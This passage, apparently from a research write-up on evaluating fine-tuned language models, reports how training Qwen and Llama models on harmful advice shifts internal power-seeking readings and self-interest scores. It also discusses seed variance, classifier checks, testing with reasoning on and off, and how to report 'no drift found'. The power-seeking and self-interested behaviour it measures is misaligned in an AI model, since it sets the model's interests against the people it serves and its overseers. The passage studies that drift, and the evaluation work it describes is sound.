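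At a harmful share of 75%, the internal power-seeking reading had reached 71% of its full shift, and self-interest drift with reasoning off had reached 71% of its maximum. The two matched less closely at other shares. At 50%, for example, the internal reading was at 49% and the drift at 35%. Both rose steadily, while behaviour with reasoning on hardly changed until the harmful share reached 90%.

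This is evidence that the 75% model had learned the change, but it doesn't predict how the model will behave after reasoning, because the readings come from the prompt alone with reasoning off. The readings also change with harmless fine-tuning. Training on correct advice shifted the power-seeking reading, and the harmful advice then added a further shift about half that size.

### How much training runs vary

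Fine-tuning twice on the same data with different random seeds produces two different models. When the training data was 100% harmful advice, self-interest drifted by −12.1 and −12.4 points in the two Qwen models with reasoning on, and by −30.6 and −25.3 points in the two Llama models. The internal readings varied more between training runs, which could differ by about 20% of the full shift on some traits, while changing the test prompts moved the readings by only 1% to 3%.

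A confidence interval based on one fine-tuned model measures uncertainty about that model's drift, not about how much drift the same recipe would produce in another run. Wang found that pairs of models differing only in their training seed showed significant differences more often than expected by chance on one test, and less often on another. A claim about a dataset or training method needs several training runs, but deciding whether to deploy one particular model doesn't.

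### Limits of the experiment

The experiment comes from a single-author preprint and covers two small models. Most of the training sets were used for only one fine-tune, and the drift came from deliberately harmful data. Drift from an ordinary fine-tune may be smaller or harder to anticipate.

The results also depend on an AI classifier. The author checked 20 of its labels and an AI assistant checked 60. The classifier agreed with these reviewers on 96% of replies that took a clear position, but it also had to label replies that misunderstood the question. Excluding replies that took no position changed the 75% result with reasoning off only slightly, from −30.4 to −27.5 points, but three marginal results were no longer significant.

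The comparison with reasoning on has another weakness: the fine-tuned models ran on different server instances from their reference, and the unmodified model's score varied by up to about 3 points between instances. A true drift of a few points at the 75% share is therefore possible, but a drift of 20 or 30 points is implausible given these data.

### Testing each setting and each behaviour

A result measured with reasoning on applies only to that setting. Someone who later turns reasoning off to save time or money is using a model with different, untested behaviour. The switch also changes the prompt template, so a small full-sequence KL with reasoning on doesn't limit how much behaviour can change with reasoning off. The experimenter should measure both settings and report how many reasoning tokens the model could use and what happened to responses that reached the limit.

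A report should also give the results for each behaviour separately. In a preliminary run covering seven kinds of behaviour, the model trained on harmful advice scored 2.6 points lower overall, with an interval from −8.2 to +2.4. The overall score therefore showed no significant drift, although self-interest had fallen by about 18 points. If seven behaviours count equally, an 18-point fall in one of them lowers the average by only 2.6 points.

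Testing more behaviours separately makes a false positive more likely. With seven independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one is 30%. Software such as *evalci* (2026) can correct for this by requiring stronger evidence when there are more comparisons. Repeating the test with new questions also helps. Kaplan wrote new self-interest questions after the preliminary run, and the estimated fall shrank from 18 points to 12. Some shrinkage is common when researchers follow up the largest effect they found.

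### What "no drift found" should say

A report that finds no drift should state how much drift could have gone undetected. The equivalence tests described earlier use a 90% confidence interval for this. The table gives the interval for three self-interest comparisons, none of which showed significant drift.

| Comparison | Observed drift (points) | 90% interval | Largest drift consistent with the interval |
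|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on, 75% harmful | −1.2 | −2.9 to +0.9 | 2.9 |
| Llama, correct advice only, compared with the original model | −2.2 | −8.6 to +4.2 | 8.6 |
| Qwen, reasoning off, 25% harmful | −4.7 | −9.2 to +0.3 | 9.2 |

Setting aside differences between servers, the first result rules out anything more than a small drift with reasoning on. The third result does not rule out a larger drift, and the larger harmful shares suggest the 4.7-point fall was probably real. Calling both results "no significant drift" would hide this difference.

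For rare behaviours, ruling out a meaningful change can take thousands of responses. Kaplan calculates that distinguishing a rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% at 80% power takes about 4,000 independent responses from each model. Even finding no cases doesn't establish that the true rate is zero. Blagojevich and Sunderland found no changed decisions among 2,400, but the 95% interval for the true rate still extended to 0.15%.
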